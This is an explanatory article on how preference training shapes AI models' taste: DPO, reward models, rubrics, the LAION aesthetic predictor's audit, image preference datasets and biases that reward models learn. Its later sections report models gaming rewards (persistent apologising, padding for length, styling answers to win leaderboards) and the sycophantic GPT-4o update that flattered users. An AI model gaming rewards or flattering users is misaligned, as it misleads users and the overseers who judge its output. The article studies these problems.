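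Every quantity in this formula is a probability that the language models can compute. Training makes the chosen output more likely relative to the rejected one, and it pushes hardest on pairs the model ranks in the wrong order. In the goldfish example, the loss is lowest when the odds of couplets have risen 58-fold, so DPO has the same 98% target as RLHF.

DPO can miss that target because its loss depends only on the gap between the two outputs. The chosen poem can become less likely as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster, and the lost probability then goes to poems that no rater has seen. DPO also usually works from a fixed set of pairs, while RLHF scores new outputs as the model changes. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert attributes DPO's slightly lower maximum performance to this dependence on the dataset's coverage.

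The method spread in about autumn 2023, once developers found suitable data and settings, with open models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2. It suits teams that want a simple, stable process and already have preference pairs. Several open models of 2025 used it in some form, including SmolLM 3, Olmo 3, Liquid AI's LFM2 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3. Lambert regards it as a path to a solid model, "but not to the best model", since most laboratories have the engineers to run methods with higher peak performance.

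#### The version for image generators

Most diffusion models that generate images start from random noise and remove it over many steps. Calculating the exact probability of a finished picture is impractical, so DPO can't be applied to them unchanged. Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues published in late 2023, instead adds noise to both pictures in a pair and measures how well the model removes it. Training improves the model's noise removal on the chosen picture relative to the rejected one, with a frozen copy of the model as the baseline.

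*Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025), a comparison of such methods, suggests that the rejected pictures are useful. On one set of requests, ordinary fine-tuning raised the average ImageReward score of SDXL, an open image generator, from 0.51 to 0.58, while Diffusion-DPO raised it to 0.76. ImageReward is a model fitted to human preferences.

But the gain depends on which model scores the pictures. In *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025), pictures from SDXL trained with Diffusion-DPO beat those from the original in 73% of comparisons when scored by PickScore, another preference model, but in only 51% when scored by an aesthetic predictor. PickScore and Diffusion-DPO both learned from Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of choices, so the 73% is partly a check that the training worked as designed. Diffusion-DPO seems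 to have taught SDXL what Pick-a-Pic's users liked, which overlaps only partly with what the aesthetic predictor scores highly.

### Choosing among finished outputs

A developer can also use a reward model without retraining the main model. In best-of-*n* sampling, the model writes *n* answers to a request, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. This works well when the developer can't retrain the model, or when one good answer is worth the computation needed to generate many. OpenAI's WebGPT, an early question-answering system, picked its answers this way in 2021. Researchers also use the method as a baseline to compare with reinforcement learning.

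Best-of-*n* can be just as one-sided as RLHF. If half of a model's goldfish poems are in couplets and the reward model scores every couplet poem above every loose one, the best of six will be in couplets 98% of the time. The size of the preference makes no difference, because best-of-*n* uses only the order of the scores. If raters had preferred couplets only 51% of the time, the optimum for RLHF with β at 0.1 would be about 60% couplets, but best-of-six would still return them 98% of the time.

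Filtering, or rejection sampling, uses the selected answers to change the model itself. The model writes perhaps 10 to 30 answers to each request, the reward model scores them, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring ones. This is ordinary training to imitate examples, so it doesn't require reinforcement learning. Meta used rejection sampling for Llama 2 Chat in 2023.

The rule for selecting training answers affects what the model learns. Keeping the best answer to each request covers every kind of request, but keeping the highest-scoring answers overall may leave several answers to easy requests and none to hard ones, as Lambert warns. For creative work, the second rule could fill the training set with whichever genres the reward model tends to score highly. Developers can filter existing material in the same way, for example by using an aesthetic predictor to choose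 the pictures an image generator learns from.

People can also choose the training examples. A few editors or photographers with good taste pick a small set of excellent ones, and the developer fine-tunes the model on those. *LIMA* (2023) argued for this approach in language models, on the grounds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and needs only a small, careful set of examples to learn how to present it. Meta applied a similar idea to its image generator Emu the same year.

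The RLHF Book accepts that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially, but it rejects LIMA's broader argument because the gains often don't carry over to harder abilities such as reasoning. That objection matters less for taste, because a developer who wants plainer prose or better-composed photographs is trying to change the style of the output, which small sets of examples do well. But good examples don't show the model what to avoid, as a preference pair does by including the rejected output.

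### Judges that reason and follow rubrics

A reward model returns a number without an explanation. A capable language model can act as the judge instead. It receives the request, two answers and instructions, writes out its reasoning, and then picks a winner or declares a tie. Developers can turn its verdicts into preference pairs for DPO or rewards for reinforcement learning.

Anthropic's constitutional AI (2022) was the earliest documented use of this approach at scale. A model compared two answers using a written principle, such as whether an answer encouraged violence. Researchers then checked which label, "A" or "B", the model gave a higher probability. Newer judge models usually generate an explanation before choosing.

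Model judges are attractive because they are much cheaper than human raters. Lambert estimates in *Lecture 7* that a human preference costs from $1 to more than $10 per request, while a model's costs less than a cent. He also repeats a rule of thumb from early debates that human data is noisy but has little bias, while data from models has less noise but more bias. This matters for taste because many of the different mistakes made by a thousand human raters average out, while a judge model that favours ornate metaphors will reward them in every pair. Model judges are also inconsistent and tend to favour their own writing. They are easier to set up than models trained specifically as reward models, but have generally done worse on tests designed for reward models.

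A rubric makes the judge's standard more explicit by listing what a good answer should contain. In one of Lambert's examples, a museum curator wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition about ancient mysteries. The rubric's hard rules require exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period, with a short account of its significance. Under the softer principles, the answer should be clearly organised and use language that arouses curiosity. The judge checks each item, and the results add up to a reward.

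The rubric divides one large judgement into several smaller ones. Almost any judge can count five artefacts, but the hardest judgement, whether the language arouses curiosity, still requires taste. Language models often write the rubrics too, using a template that a person has prepared. One template for science questions requires 7 to 20 items, sorts them into essential, important and optional, and subtracts points for common mistakes.

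Rubrics became popular in late 2024 and 2025 as a way to extend the success of verifiable rewards to open-ended work. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions worked better than using either alone. It also covers two writing systems, Writing-Zero (2025), which uses a judge that compares two pieces according to written principles, and ACE-RL (2025), which generates new criteria for each instruction. *Writer-R1* (2026) uses its rubrics both to guide the model as it writes and to reward the result.

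Fixed rubrics stop being useful as a model improves. Reinforcement learning depends on differences in score between answers to the same request. If a rubric rewards answers for containing five artefacts and every answer does, that rule adds the same amount to every score and the model learns nothing from it. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) changes the rubric during training as the model comes to satisfy some of its criteria.

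A judge that scores answers one at a time can have trouble telling good ones apart, and the model being trained can learn to exploit the scoring. To address this, *Open Rubric System* (2026) uses a judge that compares answers in pairs, with criteria adapted to each comparison. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that human experts agreed more closely when they compared paintings than when they rated them.

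### What developers use in 2025 and 2026

Leading laboratories don't publish their complete training recipes, but the broad outline is public. According to the RLHF Book, preference training mainly shapes style. RLHF attracted most of the interest in post-training in early 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and is now one part of a longer process. Many of the most advanced systems also use rubrics, according to the publisher Manning's summary of the book's chapter on synthetic data. Developers of image generators have followed the language laboratories, and *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) describes a recent attempt to train such models by reinforcement learning.

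Models now supply many of the judgements. Most recent DPO training uses preferences from a strong language model, and Nemotron 3 learned partly from answers that a judge model had scored. Olmo 3's developers also used pairs that needed no judge. They could choose an answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and reject one from the tiny Qwen3-0.6B, on the theory that the gap in quality matters more than who wrote the answers. This assumption is reasonable for most tasks, but for taste it means that the larger model's habits, including its clichés, count as better.

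Distillation, in which one model learns from another, can pass on taste without any preference pairs. In one recent form, the student writes an answer and a teacher model scores each word by how likely the teacher would have been to write it. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each learned from several specialised teachers. If one of the teachers has had preference training, the student will presumably pick up some of its preferences.

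Human judgement has kept its commercial value. Academic studies often find that models' preferences work about as well as people's, at least for chat, and later work suggests sending the hard cases to people and the rest to models. But according to Lambert, leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. He adds that the advantage may come partly from knowing what users ask for and from the signals users leave as they work.

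## How did aesthetic scoring shape AI images and designs?

Before developers trained image generators on preference pairs, they used human taste to select training pictures. Many relied on the LAION aesthetic predictor, a small model from 2022 that estimates how much people will like a picture. Early versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, were trained mostly on pictures that this predictor had scored highly.

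### The LAION aesthetic predictor

LAION is a non-profit organisation that Christoph Schuhmann, a German high-school teacher, founded in 2021 to create open datasets for AI. Its LAION-5B dataset lists 5.86 billion pictures on the web, with their captions. Many have no artistic interest. In *Models All The Way Down*, Buschek and Thorp counted 140 million from the online-shop platform Shopify and 72 million from SlidePlayer, a site for PowerPoint presentations. By their calculation, looking at each picture for one second would take 781 years of full-time work, so Schuhmann needed a model to pick out the attractive ones.

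His predictor never receives the picture itself. CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match pictures with captions, first turns the picture into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that describes its content and style. The predictor multiplies each number *e* by a weight *w* and adds the results to a constant *b*:

score = *w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + … + *b*

Training adjusts the model's weights until its scores come close to the ratings people gave when asked how much they liked an image on a scale from 1 to 10. A model this small can score billions of pictures with little compute. But its scores can reflect only what CLIP's embeddings record, and it has no information about what a picture is for.

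Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced the ratings to three sources:

| Source | Images | Average ratings per image | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs from the contest site DPChallenge | 255,530 | 210 | Members of the site, 2002–2012 |
| AI-generated pictures | 146,372 | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| Logos from LAION-5B | 26,730 | 1.5 | 18 volunteers |

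The contest site is in English, and its most active reviewers are mostly middle-aged photography enthusiasts from small American cities, according to Buschek and Thorp. Among the AI enthusiasts, the 50 most active gave 87.4% of the ratings. According to their dataset's documentation, most of them probably live in the United States and Europe, and their taste leans towards fantasy and the "nerdy". The AI pictures and logos made up about 40% of the training images, and for most of them, the measure of "how much people like it" was a single person's rating.

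Schuhmann made the remaining choices by eye. In *LAION-AESTHETICS*, Schuhmann (2022) says that some more complex networks predicted the ratings slightly more accurately, but that the simple one gave the most appealing results "in our subjective view". He chose the mix of the three datasets the same way. In a YouTube video that Taylor and colleagues found through LAION's Discord server, he says that using each dataset once was best according to his "subjective taste". This was a reasonable way to choose, since a low prediction error doesn't guarantee that the top-ranked pictures out of billions will look good. But it also means that he put his own taste ahead of the raters' scores where the two favoured different models.

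Schuhmann treated the predictor as a first attempt and asked for volunteers to improve it. A contributor called hlky retrained it with a newer version of CLIP but the same ratings. In *COLLABORATION BETWEEN LAION AND THE STABLE HORDE*, Thoukydidis and hlky describe those ratings as limited. According to Taylor and colleagues, LAION had not released a new aesthetic model of its own by January 2026.

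#### What the averages hide

Naila Murray, Luca Marchesotti and Florent Perronnin, who collected the contest photographs in 2012, kept the full spread of votes for each one. They found that the photographs voters disagreed on most tended to be unconventional, for example because they used a technique in a new way. Schuhmann's predictor was trained only on the averages. If half the voters give a photograph 10 and the other half give it 2, it averages 6, the same as one that everyone gives a 6. The average summarizes most photographs well, because their votes cluster around it, but it doesn't show that some people loved the unusual ones.

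The contest scores also depended on the theme. Members judged how good a photograph was for its contest's subject, such as skyscapes, and entries on unpleasant subjects such as fear tended to score lower. The predictor treats all these scores as one scale, so it may have learned to give lower scores to gloomy pictures, even those that were the best in their contest.

### How the scores selected training pictures

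Schuhmann scored the 2.37 billion pictures in LAION-5B that had English captions and published the results as overlapping sets. About 600 million pictures scored 5 or higher, 12 million scored 6 or higher, and 625,000 scored 6.5 or higher.

According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion* page, the first version of the generator trained for 431,000 steps on pictures with any aesthetic score, then for 515,000 steps on only those that scored above 5. Later releases added at least 195,000 more steps of the second kind, so filtered pictures made up more than 60% of the training. The same filter also removed pictures that were small or probably watermarked, so it is hard to say how much the aesthetic score alone changed the output. Midjourney, a commercial generator, also fine-tuned on pictures that scored 5 or higher, according to Buschek and Thorp.

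Researchers also use the predictor to grade generated pictures. One measure is the percentage of a generator's pictures that score above 6.5. A generator trained on pictures the predictor scored highly has an advantage on this test, regardless of what people think of its pictures.

### The 2026 audit

Taylor and colleagues first published their audit of the predictor in January 2026. They examined the captions of about 1.2 billion pictures that LAION had already scored. They also ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York and 81,444 from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly modern Western art. They focused on images that scored at least 6.5, which researchers commonly use as the cut-off for high quality.

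Only 177 of the museum's images passed. Of these, 98 were oil paintings or watercolours, and 55 were by the Japanese printmakers Hokusai and Hiroshige. Most of the 177 showed landscapes or people. In WikiArt, nearly every street scene by Edouard Cortès passed, but only one Picasso did.

| Group | Images | Scored 6.5 or higher | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met: European paintings | 2,289 | 35 | 5.73 |
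| Met: Asian art | 30,597 | 60 | 4.93 |
| Met: European sculpture and decorative arts | 37,709 | 1 | 4.72 |
| Met: Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 0 | 4.71 |
| Met: Islamic art | 13,054 | 0 | 4.56 |
| WikiArt: Edouard Cortès | 214 | 208 | 7.09 |
| WikiArt: Pablo Picasso | 762 | 1 | 5.51 |
| WikiArt: Salvador Dalí | 479 | 0 | 5.17 |

Taylor and colleagues read these results as an "imperial gaze" that judges art by white, Western tastes, but the counts support a narrower conclusion. European sculpture and decorative arts had almost the same low median score as the art of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. A general preference for European art would not produce that result, but a preference for flat pictures over photographs of objects would. Taylor and colleagues mention this possibility. Culture may also matter, but to measure its effect they would have to compare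 paintings with paintings and objects with objects.

They also suggest that the predictor really measures photorealism, which would make sense for a model that learned mostly from photographs. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings passed. However, Impressionist paintings had a slightly higher median score than Realist ones, and Hokusai's prints don't look much like photographs. The predictor seems to give higher scores to recognisable scenes, especially landscapes, city streets and people, and style seems to matter fairly little.

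#### Women, men and captions

The audit compared the captions of LAION's own pictures that scored above and below the 6.5 cut-off. Pictures were more likely to pass if their captions mentioned women, and less likely if they mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people. Words for women appeared in 15,706 of the passing captions, more than any other identity term in the search. "Gay" appeared in 102, "lesbian" in 20, "transgender" in 9 and "non-binary" in none.

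Taylor and colleagues call this a "male gaze", meaning that the predictor gives higher scores to images of women made to please heterosexual men. The captions do differ, but the cause isn't established. The predictor doesn't use captions, so it must be responding to something in the pictures that tend to have them. Perhaps it scores studio portraits highly, and photographers label more of those "woman" than "man". The paintings fit the male gaze explanation less well, because only 3 of WikiArt's 1,923 nudes passed, compared with 693 of 14,112 portraits.

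It is equally hard to say how much the raters' backgrounds or Schuhmann's choices contributed to any of these patterns. Retraining the predictor without the contest photographs, or with ratings from other countries, would test this directly.

The 6.5 cut-off also overstates the effect on Stable Diffusion, which used a cut-off of 5. More than half of the Picassos and Dalís scored above 5, though most of the museum's Islamic art did not. Stable Diffusion's filter reduced the amount of some kinds of art without removing them entirely. The 6.5 set is much narrower, and researchers have often used it to fine-tune generators and test new training methods.

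### From scores to choices

In 2023 researchers began to train image reward models on comparisons between images, so raters no longer had to agree on what a score of 7 meant. These models also take the user's request into account. The LAION predictor ignores it, and would give an attractive picture of a sunset the same high score even if the user had asked for a diagram of a bicycle.

For *ImageReward* (2023), annotators spent two months judging pictures made for 8,878 requests from real users. They rated each picture on how well it matched the request, how well it was made and whether it was harmless, then ranked the pictures for each request. Ranking a few pictures produces many pairs to compare. The rankings yielded 136,892 pairs, or about 15 per request, which is the number six ranked pictures give. Caldas Vianna reports in *Visual Artificial Intelligence's Matter of Taste* that the annotators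 came through a professional company and that most had university degrees. He argues that rating systems like these pass on the taste of people with a particular education and access to computers, and that developers should collect ratings from people who never use image generators.

*Pick-a-Pic* (2023) instead collected choices from people who were using an image generator for their own purposes. Users of its free web application typed a request, saw two pictures and clicked on the better one or declared a tie. The first release contained over 500,000 examples, and the second has 851,293 pairs for 58,960 requests, according to *FestDPO* (2026). The users knew what they had wanted, whereas hired annotators have to guess, but they were also people who enjoy making AI pictures. Each user has an anonymous number in the dataset, so *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) could fit separate reward models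 to individual users.

A third series, the Human Preference Score (HPS), began with about 25,000 choices among 98,000 pictures, made by another group of enthusiasts, users of the Stable Foundation Discord server. The second version was much larger, and *BalancedDPO* (2025) reports that it had 798,090 choices on 433,760 pairs. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) gives the first version's figures but labels them as the second's. HPSv3, which Yuhang Ma and colleagues published in 2025, increased the total to 1.17 million comparisons and added real photographs to the generated pictures.

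Developers could use these models to train a generator as well as to choose its training data. ImageReward's creators used its scores to adjust a diffusion model directly, and HPS's creators used theirs to tune Stable Diffusion, according to *An Evaluation Framework for Product Images Background Inpainting based on Human Feedback* (2024).

Most of the pictures in Pick-a-Pic came from generators of 2022 and 2023, which often made obvious mistakes. It doesn't take much taste to choose a person with five fingers on one hand over a person with seven, so a reward model trained on such choices can learn to avoid deformities without learning much about which of two well-made pictures is better. More data has not removed this limitation, and *FestDPO* was still using the dataset in September 2026.

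Some later datasets record more specific judgements. MHP contains about 918,000 comparisons on four separate qualities, and VisionReward splits the overall judgement into about 63 yes-or-no questions. Both still mainly cover photograph-like pictures.

### Emu and Krea: choosing pictures deliberately

Meta trained its 2023 image generator, Emu, on 1.1 billion captioned pictures, then fine-tuned it on about 2,000 hand-picked ones. Automatic filters, including an aesthetic score and the number of likes a picture had received, first reduced billions of candidates to about 200,000. General annotators cut these to 20,000, and specialists who understood composition, lighting and colour picked the final set.

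In Meta's tests, people preferred the fine-tuned Emu to the version without this last stage 82.9% of the time. They also preferred it to SDXL on visual appeal in 68% to 71% of comparisons. This is strong evidence that a few thousand pictures can change how a generator's output looks. It is weaker evidence for the effect of the specialists' taste, because the aesthetic score, the likes and the first group of annotators had already filtered the pictures they saw.

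Krea went further in July 2025, when it released FLUX.1 Krea, an image generator it had trained with Black Forest Labs. In an essay published with the model, Krea blamed the "AI look" of waxy skin, blurred backgrounds and dull compositions on developers who optimise for benchmarks. It also criticised the LAION predictor for favouring women, blurred backgrounds, soft textures and bright pictures. Krea has a commercial interest in distinguishing its model from competitors', but the audit's caption results support its claim that the predictor favours women.

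Krea accepts that large and varied data helps with anatomy, legible lettering and following the request, because nearly everyone wants the same thing in those areas. But it argues that mixing people's tastes harms aesthetics. Suppose half the raters love sparse black-and-white photographs and the other half love crowded, colourful ones. A model trained on both may produce moderately busy pictures in muted colours, which neither half would have chosen. Krea therefore trained towards a single opinionated taste, its own, using pictures and preferences that fitted it.

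People who don't share Krea's taste get a worse model. The argument against averaging people's choices also depends on their tastes conflicting. If people mostly share a taste and differ only in small, unpredictable ways, averaging will cancel out the differences and do no harm.

### What professional designers prefer

TASTE, the graphic-design dataset rather than Anthropic's benchmark, offers some evidence on this question. Zhu and colleagues published it in May 2026. It contains posters, logos, flyers and other designs generated by FLUX.2 max, GPT Image 1.5, Nano Banana 2 and Seedream 5.0 Lite. One panel of five designers judged overall preference, mood, visual hierarchy, colour harmony and typography quality. The other panel judged overall preference and whether the colours, layout and text matched the description. The designers lived in eight countries, including Pakistan, Armenia and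 Jordan, and had four to ten years of experience.

Zhu and colleagues compared the designers' agreement with agreement in same-sized samples from other datasets. The average correlation between two people's rankings was 0.14 for kinds of sushi, 0.22 for films and 0.30 for pictures in HPSv2's test set. For the designers, it ranged from 0.10 on colour harmony to 0.22 on whether the text was right. Designers thus agree about designs roughly as much as people agree about sushi and films, and less than annotators agree about generated pictures.

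Zhu and colleagues also checked whether the designers fell into groups with opposing tastes by counting cycles, in which a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random votes would produce a cycle for 21% of requests, but the designers' votes produced one for only 6% to 15%, depending on the criterion. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designers had a weak common taste, with individual variation, and did not split into groups.

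The test can't support that conclusion by itself. If three designers shared one taste and the other two shared another, the three would win every vote and there would be no cycles. The 4–1 votes, which made up 36% of the total, are better evidence, because two such camps would produce only 5–0 and 3–2 votes. Still, a panel of five might include only one person with a taste that thousands of designers share. Krea's argument remains open, but these designers' votes give it little support.

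#### Testing the image scorers

Zhu and colleagues then checked how often existing models picked the design that most of the panel preferred. None did much better than guessing:

| Model | Agreement with the panel's majority |
|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 54.3% |
| Six general vision-language models | 50.9–53.9% |
| PickScore, trained on Pick-a-Pic | 52.2% |
| LAION predictor | 49.9% |

The LAION predictor did worst, at 41%, on whether the requested text appeared correctly. It doesn't receive the request, so it could not check which words should appear. The low result suggests that it tended to score designs with worse text higher, perhaps because they looked less cluttered. HPSv2.1 and PickScore had a smaller handicap, since they received the paragraph about the design's purpose but not the description of its layout or style that the designers had also read. The general models received the full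 brief and did no better, but they were all open models of modest size, and stronger commercial models might do better.

A small model trained on the designers' choices reached 61%. Zhu and colleagues compare this with 74% for a single designer, but their calculation counts each designer's own vote as part of the majority. Five designers choosing at random would score about 69% by that measure. Comparing each designer with only the other four, and counting ties as half, gives about 60%, so the trained model may predict the panel about as well as another designer would.

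That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the model was right on only 65% of the pairs where all five designers agreed, barely better than its 60% on the pairs that split them 3–2. A designer's score is low because agreement on the close pairs is near chance, but the model also gets about a third of the easy pairs wrong. Zhu and colleagues chose this version from several after seeing results on the same test, so its score is probably a little too high.

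#### Position bias and sensitivity to content

The six general models were also influenced by the order of the pictures. Zhu and colleagues showed them every pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and counted the pair as a tie if the model chose the same position both times. This happened on 44% of pairs for Gemma-3-27B, the least biased model, and 87% for Kimi-VL, the most biased.

The models with the strongest position bias were also the most accurate on the pairs where they chose the same picture in either order. The smallest Qwen3-VL model chose by position 78% of the time, but agreed with the designers on 63% of the remaining pairs. The largest chose by position 46% of the time and agreed with the designers on 57% of the rest. The two effects almost cancelled out, so the smallest model scored 53.0% overall and the largest 53.6%.

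Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between position bias and sensitivity to content, with the more biased models better at seeing differences when they give consistent verdicts. A simpler explanation is that a model that strongly favours the first picture chooses the second only when it is obviously better. Its consistent verdicts would then come from easier pairs, and its higher accuracy would not mean that it was better at judging images. Comparing all six models on the same set of pairs would help settle the question.

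## What do models learn from raters that the raters did not intend?

A reward model usually learns from raters' choices without their reasons, so it picks up any feature that helps predict those choices, including some the raters would not defend. RLHF then makes the main model produce more of those features.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The model in training began to apologise persistently, its scores rose, and the training run collapsed.

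A feature that raters only mildly favour can spread in the same way. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples from a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one of two answers used lists or similar structure, raters chose that answer 65.5% of the time. With the same β of 0.1 as in the couplet example, a model that began by using lists in half its answers would end up using them in 99.8%. This calculation attributes the whole preference to lists, though some of those answers were probably better in other ways too. But a reward model has the same difficulty separating the effect of lists from that of other qualities.

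### Length

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of RLHF's effect came from length alone. They trained small Llama models on three sets of preferences: people's choices between answers to general questions, votes on answers to technical questions, and machine-made preferences for conversations. The average answer to the general questions grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). Comparing only answers of similar length removed 98% of the rise in the reward score for general questions, 73% for conversations and 47% for technical questions. However, the technical answers started close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

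Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. On the general questions, the resulting model beat the original in 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. For conversations, the figures were 64% and 63%. The judges were OpenAI models, which may favour long answers themselves. However, when the longest of eight answers from the original model was selected for each general question, it won only 48% of comparisons, even though these answers were longer than those from the length-trained model. Training for length therefore seems to have improved the answers in other ways. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding and so favoured more descriptive answers.

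None of the remedies worked on all three datasets. One balanced the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On the general questions, this removed most of the link between length and score. But the reward model's accuracy also fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, so most of what it had learned was apparently to judge answers by length.

Later methods correct the reward model more selectively. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fits a curve to the relation between length and reward, whereas earlier corrections often assumed a straight line. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) adds a training term that discourages dependence on length. Both reduced the preference for longer answers.

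Correcting a reward model's preference for long answers can also leave it biased against them. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had one wrong answer and two correct ones, a short version averaging 171 words and a long version averaging 477. A reward model with no length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often in either version. An older model did better with the long version. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to remove the preference for length, did worse with it and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

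Fein and colleagues found a direction in each reward model's internal activity that separated wordy answers from concise ones, and removed it before the model computed its score. When the models chose the best of 64 answers to each problem, the link between length and score almost disappeared. The accuracy of the chosen answers rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%, so length had not caused many of the mistakes.

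### Formatting and tone on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, ranks models by the votes of users who compare two anonymous answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains how the organisation behind it tried to separate style from substance. It added style to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ(*s*(A) − *s*(B) + γ₁*z*₁ + γ₂*z*₂ + …)

Here *s* is a model's strength, each *z* is a difference in style between the two answers, and each γ measures how much that difference affects the vote. For length, *z* starts as the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens count as nearly equal, while answers of 20 and 40 count as very different. Fitting the strengths and the γ values together gives each model a strength with the estimated effect of style removed.

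Length had by far the largest effect, with a γ of 0.249. The figures for lists, headers and bold text were between 0.019 and 0.031. Some models moved a long way:

| Model | Rank on all prompts, before and after | Rank on hard prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
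| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |

In 2025 the leaderboard, now called Arena, extended the method to emojis and tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the adjusted ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. In April 2025 the leaderboard's operators said that the Llama model Meta had entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes another leaderboard that adjusts for length and formatting, and for loading time, since users may favour an answer that arrives sooner.

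An adjusted ranking may not be more accurate. LMSYS points out that answers with step-by-step reasoning may be both longer and more often correct, in which case adjusting for length takes away credit the model earned. Tone can also serve a legitimate purpose. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them.

### Testing one feature at a time

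Pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature can show which of these preferences people share. Bharadwaj and colleagues made such pairs by having a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with those of several reward models.

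People mostly wanted the structure, and the reward models disagreed with the majority on only about 15% of those pairs. On jargon and vagueness they disagreed on more than half, which is worse than guessing, because they favoured both features much more than people did. Removing every stylistic preference from a reward model would therefore make it worse at predicting what readers want, at least for lists.

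The models picked the structured version 89.5% of the time, compared with 65.5% in the training data. This doesn't prove that they exaggerated the raters' preference, because a reward model that gave lists a tiny but constant bonus would pick the structured version of an otherwise identical answer every time. On jargon and vagueness, the models often chose the opposite of what people wanted, which is more worrying.

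As a remedy, Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated version was the rejected one. The models' average disagreement with the majority of raters fell from 39.4% to 32.5% of pairs. Some of the remaining disagreement may be noise, since each majority came from three raters. The method needs a person to decide which features are faults, because if every list were rejected, the models would learn to penalize a format most raters liked.

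### Agreement and flattery

A bias toward agreeing with users is harder to correct than a bias toward length because users are often right. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly, then added a suggested answer from the user. When the suggestion was wrong, the five models favoured it between 24% and 63% of the time. One of them favoured the user's answer 99.6% of the time when it was right and 58% when it was wrong. Removing a single direction from the models' internal activity had worked for length, but it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong users without reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems.

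It is less clear that raters taught the models to flatter. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' controlled pairs, people and reward models each chose the flattering version about half the time, while commercial language models acting as judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. A developer who replaces raters with such judges to save money could therefore introduce flattery that the raters did not favour. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports more broadly that judge models' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of alignment.

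But the people in that experiment were reading answers to somebody else's opinions. Much of the feedback on chatbots comes from users reading answers to their own, and those users may respond differently to praise.

#### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company had seen the problem by Sunday 27 April, and that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

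OpenAI's first account of the cause, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". A fuller account, published on 2 May, describes several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Neither account compares versions trained with and without the ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed.

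Before the launch, OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, and a small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but their concerns were about its tone and style, and no pre-launch test measured flattery. OpenAI released the model anyway and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI says the testers' work involves "judgment and taste", and in this case their taste gave a better warning than the users' approval did.

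The company promised to test for flattery before future launches, and to block a release over concerns about a model's behaviour even when user trials look good. It also planned to offer a choice of personalities, because one default could not suit 500 million weekly users. Offering a choice is a sensible response to differences in how much warmth people want, but it doesn't help a user who enjoys hearing that an impulsive decision is a good one.

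### Confident answers that are wrong

Raters can prefer a wrong answer if its other qualities are easier to see. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) asked crowd workers, experts and language models to compare deliberately flawed answers. The judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes, probably because anyone can see that an answer is short, while finding a factual error takes knowledge or time. The experiment didn't isolate the effect of a confident tone.

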